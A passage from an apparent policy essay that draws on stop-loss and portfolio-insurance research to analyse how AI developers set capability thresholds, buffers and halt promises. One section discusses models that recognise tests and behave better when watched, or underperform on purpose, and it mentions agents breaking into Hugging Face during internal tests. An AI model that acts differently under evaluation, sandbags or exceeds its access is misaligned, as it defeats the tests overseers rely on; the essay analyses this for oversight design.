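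They also added flash crashes, in which the price fell by 5% to 35% about once a year and recovered completely within an hour. These hurt the percentage rule much more, since it often sold just before the recovery. Its average return dropped to 2.34%, against 5.03% for holding. Flash crashes hardly affected a rule based on moving averages over 5, 20 and 70 days, because one bad hour barely changes those averages. For the same reason, that rule would react slowly to a lasting collapse.

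These results are good evidence about small gaps but weak evidence about large ones. Under the probability distribution that Arratia and Dorador fitted, a share would open 5% below its previous close about once in 57 years, and 10% below about once in 580,000 years. Real shares have gaps of these sizes far more often, typically after bad news about the company. The simulated flash crashes were large enough to count as large gaps, but none left a lasting loss. Arratia and Dorador list the Swiss franc episode as a flash crash, yet the euro regained only a little over half of what it had lost against the franc that morning.

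They also assume that because the 30 shares are heavily traded, an investor can always sell at close to the current price. That assumption failed in the franc market when investors most needed to sell.

### A cushion and a sudden fall

An investor can sell gradually as losses grow instead of selling everything at one price. Constant proportion portfolio insurance is one way to do this. The investor chooses a floor, the value below which the portfolio must not drop. The amount above the floor is the cushion. The investor keeps a fixed multiple, m, of the cushion in shares and the rest of the portfolio in safe bonds.

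Suppose the portfolio is worth 100, the floor is 80 and m is 4. The cushion is 20, so the investor holds 80 in shares and 20 in bonds. If the shares fall by 10%, the portfolio drops to 92 and the cushion to 12. The investor now wants only 48 in shares and sells 24 of the remaining 72. If the fall continues, the shareholding shrinks towards zero and the portfolio approaches the floor without crossing it.

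This works only if the investor can keep trading as prices fall. If the shares fall by 30% at once, the 80 becomes 56 and the portfolio is worth 76, which is below the floor. In general, a sudden fall of size x costs m × cushion × x, which is more than the cushion if x is greater than 1/m. With m at 4, any sudden fall of more than 25% takes the portfolio below the floor.

Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, worked out how likely this is. If sudden falls arrive independently and at a constant average rate, then:

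Chance of breaking the floor = 1 − e^(−λT)

T is the number of years, and λ (lambda) is the average number of falls per year large enough to use up the cushion. If m is 4 and falls of 25% or more happen once every 50 years on average (λ = 0.02), the chance of breaking the floor within five years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

The size of the cushion does not appear in the formula because the investor buys more shares whenever the cushion grows. A portfolio far above its floor is therefore as likely to fall through it as one just above it. Only a smaller m reduces the risk, and small changes in m have a large effect on it. Cont and Tankov fitted their model to ten years of share prices and found that the five-year risk reached 5% at an m of about 5.5 for Microsoft and 6 for General Motors. Their Microsoft estimates imply a risk well below 1% at an m of 4 but roughly 30% at an m of 7.

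In standard models, share prices never jump, so the strategy never fails and an investor can raise the expected return without limit by increasing m. Cont and Tankov call this a paradox. It comes from assuming there will always be time to sell. An AI developer that assumed smooth progress would be just as likely to leave too little room below its limit.

### Paying for protection in advance

An investor who wants a guaranteed price can buy a put option, which is the right to sell the share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a one-year put at 90 costs 3. The table shows the investor's gain or loss on a share bought at 100, ignoring interest and other costs.

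| Share price over the year | No protection | Stop at 90 | Put at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 110 | +10 | +10 | +7 |
| Falls to 88, then recovers to 110 | +10 | −10 | +7 |
| Falls gradually to 70 | −30 | −10 | −13 |
| Jumps overnight from 92 to 70 | −30 | −30 | −13 |

The put still protects the investor through the gap. It also avoids the false trigger in the second row, because the investor doesn't have to sell when the price touches 90. The investor pays 3 every year for this protection, including years when nothing happens.

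Portfolio insurance was partly an attempt to avoid paying for a put option. Jessen explains in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance* that investors in the 1980s traded between shares and cash to imitate a put without buying one. They still bore the risk of a gap. Some managers have since paid others to take that risk. Cont and Tankov describe "crash notes", whose buyers receive regular extra interest but lose part of their money if the manager's portfolio suddenly drops by more than, say, 5%.

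Options have their own weaknesses. The seller has to be able to pay, which is least certain after a crash. The investor also has to buy before the danger is obvious, so the morning of the Swiss announcement was too late to start looking for franc options.

### How AI capabilities can jump

A developer can see a model's capabilities only by testing them, so even capabilities that grow smoothly can pass a threshold between two tests. Capabilities can also grow abruptly, since a new model may differ from the last one in size, data and training methods at once. An existing model may also become more capable without further training if someone finds a better way to use it.

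Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example. In April 2026, Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, because of a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and worries that governments' first responses are at least a year behind the technology.

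Anthropic discovered this jump while it could still withhold the model from the public. If the danger comes from customers misusing a model, a careful test between training and release can be enough, however far the model has overshot the threshold. Such a test is too late for harm during training or internal use, such as theft of the weights or the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal tests. To prevent these harms, the developer needs to act before the dangerous model exists.

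### How wide a buffer has to be

If progress follows a steady trend, a developer can calculate how far below its limit to set the trigger. One suitable trend is the growth in models' time horizons, which METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly software tasks. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

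As with Anthropic's original sixfold buffer, a model just below the trigger at one test must still be below the limit when the developer can next act:

Trigger ÷ limit = 2^(−t ÷ d)

Here t is the time until the developer can next act and d is the doubling time. With tests three months apart, the time horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.8, so the trigger must be at 56% of the limit. The right-hand column of the table allows an extra month to finish the tests and stop the work.

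| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Highest safe trigger | With a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 82% of the limit | 68% |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 56% | 46% |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 31.5% | 26% |

A month's delay is realistic. OpenAI decided that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities 25 days after finding that it couldn't rule them out. Jeon and Masturzo also built a lag into their market tests, where a stop triggered at one day's close led to a sale at the next day's close.

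Suppose a developer decides that no model may have a time horizon above 40 hours before certain safeguards are ready. Assuming no delay, it should halt at about 22 hours if it tests every three months, or at about 13 hours if it tests every six. Models with a horizon of 27 hours would already have set off both triggers. The 40-hour limit is only an illustration. Time horizon measures general ability, so a real threshold would need a test that more directly measures the danger in question.

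The calculation also assumes the tests are accurate. If they might understate a model's time horizon by a quarter, the trigger for tests run every three months drops from 56% to 42% of the limit.

The trend may also change. If the time horizon doubled every three months instead of every 3.6, a model just under the 56% trigger would be 12% over the limit at the next test. This is a practical concern because METR separately estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, a developer testing every three months would need the buffer that the table gives for testing every six months.

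A jump above the trend is an even bigger problem. At METR's doubling time, seven months of progress multiplies the time horizon by about 3.9. Epoch AI's seven-month estimate is for a different ability, so this is only a rough guide to what a jump like Mythos Preview's would do. A model at 55% of the limit, just under the trigger, would reach 98% after three months of normal growth. With the jump as well, it would reach almost four times the limit, or about 150 hours in the example.

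To absorb that jump, the trigger would have to be at about 15% of the limit, or six hours instead of 22. On the normal trend, a model would reach that trigger ten months before it reached the 40-hour limit. The next jump could also be bigger, so a buffer based on the largest jump so far has the same weakness as a stop based on how much the franc moved while the floor was in place.

### What each remedy costs

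Testing more often is the simplest way to narrow the buffer. If a developer tests partly trained versions of a model, a large leap between two finished models may turn into a series of smaller steps, and the developer can stop before the last one. But monthly tests cost about three times as much as quarterly ones, and rushed tests are less reliable. A partly trained model may also do badly only because it has not yet learned to use tools or follow instructions. The benefit also soon levels off unless the developer responds faster. If responding takes a month, moving from monthly to weekly tests would raise the safe trigger only from 68% to about 79% of the limit.

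A wider buffer needs no new tests, but the developer loses time. With the trigger at 15%, the developer could have to halt for ten months in which, on the normal trend, none of its models would have reached the limit. Many harmless models would also set off a trigger this low, so it would be hard to defend except for the most severe dangers.

Installing safeguards before training is most like buying a put option. The developer pays in advance for safeguards it may not need, but is protected if the next model jumps past the threshold. It can also keep working, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it had its ASL-3 safeguards ready for Claude Opus 4. Suppose that safeguards cost 3 units, a dangerous jump would do 99 units of harm, and the safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm, or 89.1 units. They are then worth buying if the chance of such a jump is above about 3.4% (3 ÷ 89.1).

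A safeguard differs from an option in that it may work only up to a certain level of capability, whereas a put at 90 pays out in full whether the share falls to 70 or to 10. Security that stops criminals from stealing a model may not stop a government, and monitors that catch today's agents may miss tricks used by much more capable ones. Developers should therefore match safeguards to the model that training might produce, not just the one they expect.

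It can also be hard to know which safeguards to prepare. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was still unclear what form AI's risks would take, so regulations written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. He proposes that independent testers examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous ones.

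With a trigger based on computing power, the developer knows before training starts whether a model will cross it, so no model can jump past it unnoticed. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of it. Under Amodei's proposal, the trigger only determines which models need testing, so its crudeness matters less than it would if crossing it meant a halt. However, a power to block release would not prevent harm during training.

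The remaining option is to act on a forecast. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it declared that it had met its research threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In August, it had reported only that its current pace was below the threshold. If it had also looked ahead then, it might well have made the declaration three months sooner.

A forecast that simply extends a trend works like a buffer. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a rule to halt once a model is forecast to reach the limit within six months triggers at 31.5% of the limit, as in the table. Unlike a fixed buffer, the forecast adjusts when the trend changes. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same rule would trigger at about 10%. A forecast can also account for things that no test of current models would reveal, such as plans for a much larger training run.

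But forecasts depend heavily on who makes them. According to Fox Business' *Swiss Franc Shock of 2015 Came as No Surprise for Some*, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that markets had begun to doubt the Swiss floor before it was abandoned. Yet less than a month before the Swiss National Bank announced the end of the floor, its head had promised to enforce it "with the utmost determination". An AI developer likewise knows more than anyone else about its next model, and may have reasons to sound reassuring. Outsiders could judge its forecasts better if it published its expected test scores before each training run and the actual scores afterwards. Over time, these scores would also show how often and how far models jump off the trend, which a developer needs to know to set its buffer.

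## How a known threshold changes behaviour

The calculations so far assume that the rule does not affect share prices or AI capabilities. But people who know about a threshold may change their behaviour because of it. Automatic selling can deepen the fall that triggered it, traders may rush to sell before a halt, and developers may move their work away from whatever the threshold measures. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise with share prices.

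### Selling that feeds on itself

On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, which imitates a put option by selling shares as prices fall. As Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, the insurers' computer models calculated how much to hold in shares at each price. The insurers ran these models only periodically and then traded in batches, usually selling index futures because that was cheaper than selling the shares.

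The index had lost more than 9% in the previous week. By Friday evening, the insurers had sold less than their models required. Some other institutions guessed that the insurers would sell more, and sold first.

*Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes the chain of events that many people blame for the crash. Insurers' sales pushed the price of index futures below the value of the shares in the index. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such differences, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares. Share prices then fell, and the insurers had to sell more to follow their models.

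A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If every 1% fall triggers enough selling to lower prices by a further f%, then:

Total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − f)

An initial fall of 4% becomes 5% if f is 0.2, 8% if f is 0.5 and 20% if f is 0.8. If f is 1 or more, prices keep falling until the sellers finish or other buyers step in.

The size of f depends on how much money is managed under the rule. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the official task force recalls that investors were using portfolio insurance on $60–90 billion of shares. In the earlier example, an investor with 80 in shares sold 24, or 30% of the original holding, after a 10% fall. If all the insured investors had followed that rule, they would have had to sell $18–27 billion of shares after a 10% fall. Total sales on the New York Stock Exchange on 19 October, a record day, were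 just under $21 billion.

The task force, known as the Brady Commission, blamed portfolio insurance more than other official studies did. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, quotes its figures: three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on the exchange that day, and portfolio insurers also sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of futures volume excluding floor traders' trades for themselves.

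The SEC was more cautious, calling futures trading and related strategies a significant factor in speeding up and worsening the decline, but not the "sole cause". *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which used regulators' records of large traders, attributes only 12–24% of the selling in S&P 500 futures to portfolio insurance. The Brady figure may be higher partly because it leaves out floor traders.

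Shiller questioned whether such percentages show how much difference portfolio insurance made. People had sold falling shares long before the practice had a mathematical theory, so many of the insurers' clients might have sold anyway. In his survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutional investors said they had some stop-loss policy, but only 5.5% said they used portfolio insurance. He put more weight on an unusual fear of a crash. About a third of individual investors and half of institutional investors said they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the few days before 19 October.

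The following day provides some evidence that portfolio insurers contributed to the crash. Around midday, the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index futures and options, and share prices in New York began to recover. They fell again when the futures market reopened just after 1 p.m. According to Carlson, investigators attributed the recovery partly to portfolio insurers selling less. But this was one brief episode on a chaotic day, so it is hard to say how much of the crash the insurers caused.

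### Clustered stops in currency markets

Ordinary stop-loss orders can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Osler (2002), in *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets*, studied what happens when many traders place their stops at nearly the same price. In records of 9,655 orders at one large bank, stop-loss orders to sell clustered just below round numbers, such as 123.00 yen to the dollar, and stop-loss orders to buy clustered just above them.

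Osler then looked at minute-by-minute prices for three currency pairs between January 1996 and April 1998. If stops amplify a price movement, the price should move unusually fast after crossing a round number. The dollar moved an average of 0.061% against the German mark in the 15 minutes after crossing a round number, compared with 0.054% after crossing an arbitrary one. The movement was larger for round numbers in 51 of 58 ten-day periods, which would almost never happen by chance.

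The average difference is tiny, but occasional cascades can be much larger. On 7 March 2002, the dollar fell more than 3% against the yen. Deutsche Bank described successive waves of stop-loss orders, first when the dollar fell below 130.50 yen and again when it fell below 130. Once it was below 129.80, it reached 129.40 within seconds.

Osler found that the effects usually lasted for hours rather than days, and did not think stops were the main cause of large currency movements. Even so, the study supports Han and colleagues' suggestion that stops create some of the momentum that makes them look useful.

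### Simultaneous halts by AI developers

The kind of feedback that deepened the 1987 crash could favour safety in AI development. In a crash, each investor who sells lowers the price for the next seller. But if several AI developers halt together, each has less reason to fear that the others will get ahead, so a halt by one developer could make it easier for the next to halt.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, summarises a similar proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Developers would each adopt "common limits" on their models and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

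Shared limits would still have some drawbacks. If every developer used the same faulty test, one mistake could halt all of them unnecessarily or let all of them continue into danger. Developers that halted in the same month might also compete for the same few outside testers, which would lengthen the halts. But neither problem resembles a market crash, in which stopping itself causes the loss.

### Rushing to beat a halt

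The expectation of a trading halt can disrupt a market before the halt begins. On the afternoon of 19 October 1987, the SEC's chairman said that at some unspecified point he would be interested in discussing a "very temporary" halt with the New York Stock Exchange. Carlson reports that this started rumours that the exchange would close. Traders who feared being locked into their positions sold more.

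Economists use the term "magnet effect" when a price seems to be pulled towards the level that triggers a trading halt. In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 theoretical account, traders who fear a halt bring their trades forward, which makes prices more volatile and can make the halt more likely.

Under the random-walk formula used earlier, higher volatility can make a halt much more likely even if traders are no more inclined to sell than to buy. Suppose a share index is 2% above the level that would halt trading, with an hour of trading left. If its hourly volatility is 1%, the chance of a halt is about 4.6%. If nervous trading doubles the volatility to 2%, the chance rises to about 32%.

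Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found the same pattern in a more complete model. As prices approached the level that triggers a circuit breaker, which halts trading across a market after a large fall, volatility and trading activity rose sharply and the risk of large falls increased. An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a breaker tends to lower share prices. The researchers compared markets that were identical except for the breaker, so the breaker must have caused the difference. Their data on real markets supported the model's predictions. But they found that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, so the magnet effect alone does not show that breakers are a mistake.

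In the best-known example, China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that paused trading briefly if the main share index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the rule.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility. After the first halt, the index had to fall only another two percentage points to close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry.

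Chinese shares fell further later that month without the breaker, so it was not the only cause of the trouble. Better evidence of a magnet effect comes from comparing how traders behaved at different distances from the trigger. China also limits how far each share can move in a day. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of shares that hit their upper limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the breaker.

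Other studies have found no magnet effect. Arak and Cook, in *Do Daily Price Limits Act as Magnets?* (1997), found that US Treasury bond futures prices near their daily limit tended, if anything, to move back away from it. Abad and Pascual, in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction instead of a complete halt. Traders may hurry only when a halt would leave them stuck with something they badly want to sell. The design of the trigger could matter too. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt based on volatility instead of price had a weaker magnet effect.

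### Would AI developers rush?

An AI developer expecting a halt could have similar reasons to hurry. If the rule stops only new training runs, the developer gains by starting one early. If it stops the release of a model but not its use inside the company, the developer can keep using the model to build the next one. If the developer chooses when to test, it may not have to hurry, because it can finish a training run before doing the test that might have stopped it.

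These are conjectures, and the public evidence for them is weak. The most relevant figures are in Kaplan's post. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the post in detail. By November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

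Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that month but was still using its strongest model internally. A halt on releases does not end the use of powerful models. But that internal use does not show that Anthropic sped up its internal work because of the pause. Companies finish models before releasing them, so faster progress would widen the gap between internal and public models even if nobody changed their plans.

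Some evidence points the other way. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put more effort into security and alignment. He has also suggested that companies wait several days before using a new internal model for AI research. This would remove some of the advantage of rushing a model into internal use, although a few days is short compared with the time needed to build the next one.

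The market research also suggests which AI rules are most likely to make developers rush to finish work before a halt. Vague talk of a halt gives them a reason to act early but doesn't stop them from doing so. A long halt with no clear end would make them more eager to finish beforehand than a short one would. If one rule covered training, internal use and release together, developers would gain less by moving work from one stage to another.

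### Compute thresholds

Developers can also respond to a threshold by changing what they do to keep the measurement below it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The total computing power used to train a model is an obvious candidate for this problem, because it is the criterion in several laws for which models need extra oversight.

The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, ten times as many. None of these thresholds triggers a halt. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

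Some campaigners want training to stop altogether at a compute threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" that would restrict access to computing power above a set amount. They prefer compute to tests for dangerous abilities, partly because tests can miss unknown dangers. But they recognise that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold outdated.

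Much of this had already happened by the end of 2026. Kaplan disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures include the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" still allows for the largest models to have exceeded 10²⁶.

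These figures are not evidence of evasion, because better algorithms would reduce the computing needed for a given ability with or without a legal threshold. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to such improvements. Suppose they cut the computing needed to a third every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at first would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the EU threshold.

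Anthropic's position on the law also makes evasion less likely, because a company trying to stay below a threshold would have little reason to ask for a lower one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

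If developers were avoiding the threshold, many models should fall just below 10²⁶ operations and few just above it. Outsiders cannot check this, because companies usually keep their training compute secret. Even people who follow the subject closely are very uncertain about the figures. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10²⁵ threshold because of its cost to smaller developers. The article associates leading models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, at least ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used.

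A threshold can therefore fail without anyone cheating. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. The developer would still need a great deal of computing power for experiments, producing training data and trying out new methods, but a per-run threshold would not cover that use.

Regulators can reduce this problem by updating the threshold, which the EU's law lets the European Commission do without a full vote of Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches an existing level of ability with less computing. For example, if a new model matched an older one with a tenth of the operations, the regulator might cut the threshold by a similar proportion. But the correction would come after someone had built the more efficient model, so the threshold would always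 be somewhat out of date.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal uses a different measurement, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Unlike a count of operations, the loss reflects improvements in algorithms. Developers can also measure it before the next stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks well.

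Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. One reason is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
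| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The relationship between loss and capability also changes over time. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but the rise in their capability scores had not sped up nearly as much.

Developers could also deliberately raise the measured loss without making the finished model less useful, for example by changing how they finish pretraining or by giving the model an additional objective. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers pay for what a model can do and do not care about its pretraining loss. By contrast, a developer that wanted a lower score on a broad capability test would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result.

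This argument is persuasive for released models but weaker for internal ones. A company loses no customers by understating the abilities of a model it has not released, and internal models are the most likely to speed up AI research.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to misbehave. The limit might then increase the real danger even as the measured danger falls.

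Kaplan supports this with results from four Claude models that went through the same later stages of training. In an automated check for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 as the pretrained models got larger and stronger. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also accepts that a stronger pretrained model may be harder to monitor, because it can do more reasoning without writing it down.

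Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, since a limit on loss would restrict its own models. But people with no such interest have raised some of the same objections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing these figures but warns that they leave out at least half the picture. He also says that loss is hard to compare between companies because their training data differs and their models divide up text differently.

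### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a share price does not change because an investor is watching it. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than the company's other recent models did. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of the model considered this possibility in nearly all of the institute's alignment tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra also found more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

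Suppose a model misbehaves in real work but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Then:

Measured rate = true rate × (1 − s)

Here, s is the share of tests the model recognises. If a developer has promised to halt at a misbehaviour rate of 2% and measures 1.6%, the model appears to be just below the threshold. The table shows what the true rate would be.

| Share of tests recognised | True rate if the test shows 1.6% |
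|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 16% |

The model's true rate would reach the threshold if it recognised only a fifth of the tests. Running 100 times as many tests would cut the random error to a tenth, but the result would still be about 1.6%.

A similar problem arises if a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. In either case, the errors no longer fall evenly above and below the true value. A result just below the threshold is weak evidence of safety, while a result above it is still good evidence of danger. Developers would need a wider buffer, but they cannot calculate its size without knowing how much the model's behaviour changes.

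The 2026 findings are limited because a count of suspicious remarks does not measure the important quantity, which is the difference in behaviour between tests and real use. A model may suspect a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise. It may also be just as suspicious during real work. If that were true of Mythos 5.2, its suspicion would not create a difference between the two situations, and the test results could still be accurate.

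In the results that Kaplan used to compare the four Claude models, Fable 5.2 had the best score for alignment but also the highest score for awareness of being evaluated. These scores could mean that it is better aligned than the smaller models, or that it is better at noticing when Anthropic is checking.

### Secret thresholds, more measures and outside testers

Keeping the threshold secret would stop a developer from aiming just below it, but only if someone else set it. Most AI developers set their own thresholds, so an independent tester or a regulator would have to choose the number and keep it from the developer. Even then, the public could not tell whether the developer had kept its promise to halt.

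Usually only the trader and the bank know about a stop-loss order. Osler's research suggests that other traders may therefore mistake the automatic selling for a sale by someone with bad news, and sell as well. If an AI developer suddenly halted without explanation, its rivals and governments might similarly draw the wrong conclusion.

A better compromise is to publish the threshold but keep the test questions and dates secret. Outsiders could then check the promise, and the developer would find it harder to prepare a model for a particular test or schedule its training around one. A model could still recognise the general style of a test.

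Using several measures also makes evasion harder. If a developer must halt when any one of three measurements crosses its threshold, it has to keep all three low to avoid halting. But using more measures causes more false triggers, as in the earlier example of 20 tests on a harmless model.

Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and adding tests of the finished model. He would also track whether models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three company-wide measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If a developer moved work from large training runs to experiments, the third measure would be more likely to detect the change than a threshold of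 10²⁶ operations per run.

Such figures also need checking. Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) propose that companies record what they use their chips for and publish the share used to make AI more capable. They argue that a basic version of this would be too easy to cheat if companies were under pressure to slow down. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be enough to confirm a large change, such as a cut from 66% of computing power to 20%, but not a small one.

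Outside testers could check the figures and choose how to test the models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having independent evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could test internal models before anyone outside knew the models existed.

A model might recognise an outsider's test as easily as the developer's own, so independence does not solve the problem of test recognition. Evaluators with enough access could compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its real work. If the model misbehaved more often in real work, they could estimate how far to adjust the threshold.

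This would work best for fairly common faults. If a model did something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, evaluators would need to examine about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of finding an example. They would also find it only after the model had acted. For faults that could cause a catastrophe the first time they occur, the developer would still need safeguards that work whether or not the model passes its tests.

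## Keeping a promise to halt when rivals continue

A halt threshold does nothing if the developer ignores it. Many investors expect that they would ignore their own limits, which is one reason they leave stop-loss orders with a broker. An AI developer has another reason to ignore a threshold, because competitors may continue the same work after the developer halts.

### Why investors bind themselves

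In *The Disposition to Sell Winners Too Early and Ride Losers Too Long*, Shefrin and Statman (1985) named the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have gained and keep shares that have lost. They explained it partly by regret. A loss on paper may still turn into a gain, but selling makes it final and forces the investor to admit a mistake.

Odean (1998) measured how much more readily investors sell winners than losers in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, using the records of 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker from 1987 to 1993. On each day an investor sold something, Odean counted the account's holdings at a gain and at a loss, and the fraction of each that the investor sold. Investors sold 14.8% of their winners and 9.8% of their losers, so they were about one and a half times as likely to sell a winner as a loser. The pattern reversed in December,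 when selling a loser cuts the year's tax bill. The habit cost investors money, because the winners they sold beat the losers they kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the following year.

A stop-loss order should help, but people who use one may already be more disciplined. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment in *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect* (2017). Some participants could set limits at which the computer would sell for them. Others could set limits but received only a reminder when the price reached them. The automatic orders reduced the disposition effect, mainly because participants sold more of their losers, while reminders made little difference.

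Traders use the term "mental stop" for a plan to sell at a set price, such as 90, that they must carry out themselves. They have to act to make the sale happen, at the moment when selling is most painful. A stop-loss order placed with a broker takes effect at the set price unless the investor cancels it first, which is usually possible at any time before it triggers.

Binding yourself is useful only if your later decision would be worse than your earlier one. Odean's figures suggest that this is true of many investors. An AI developer that abandons a halt may be making a similar mistake, perhaps because it has spent so much money on the model, and a rigid promise helps in that case. But the developer may also have learned something important since it made the promise, such as that a less careful rival is about to release the same capability. Holding it to the promise could then do harm.

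### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to an unconditional promise. The company said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quotes this passage.

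Anthropic's promise to halt always had an exception, as GovAI explains. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. It would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

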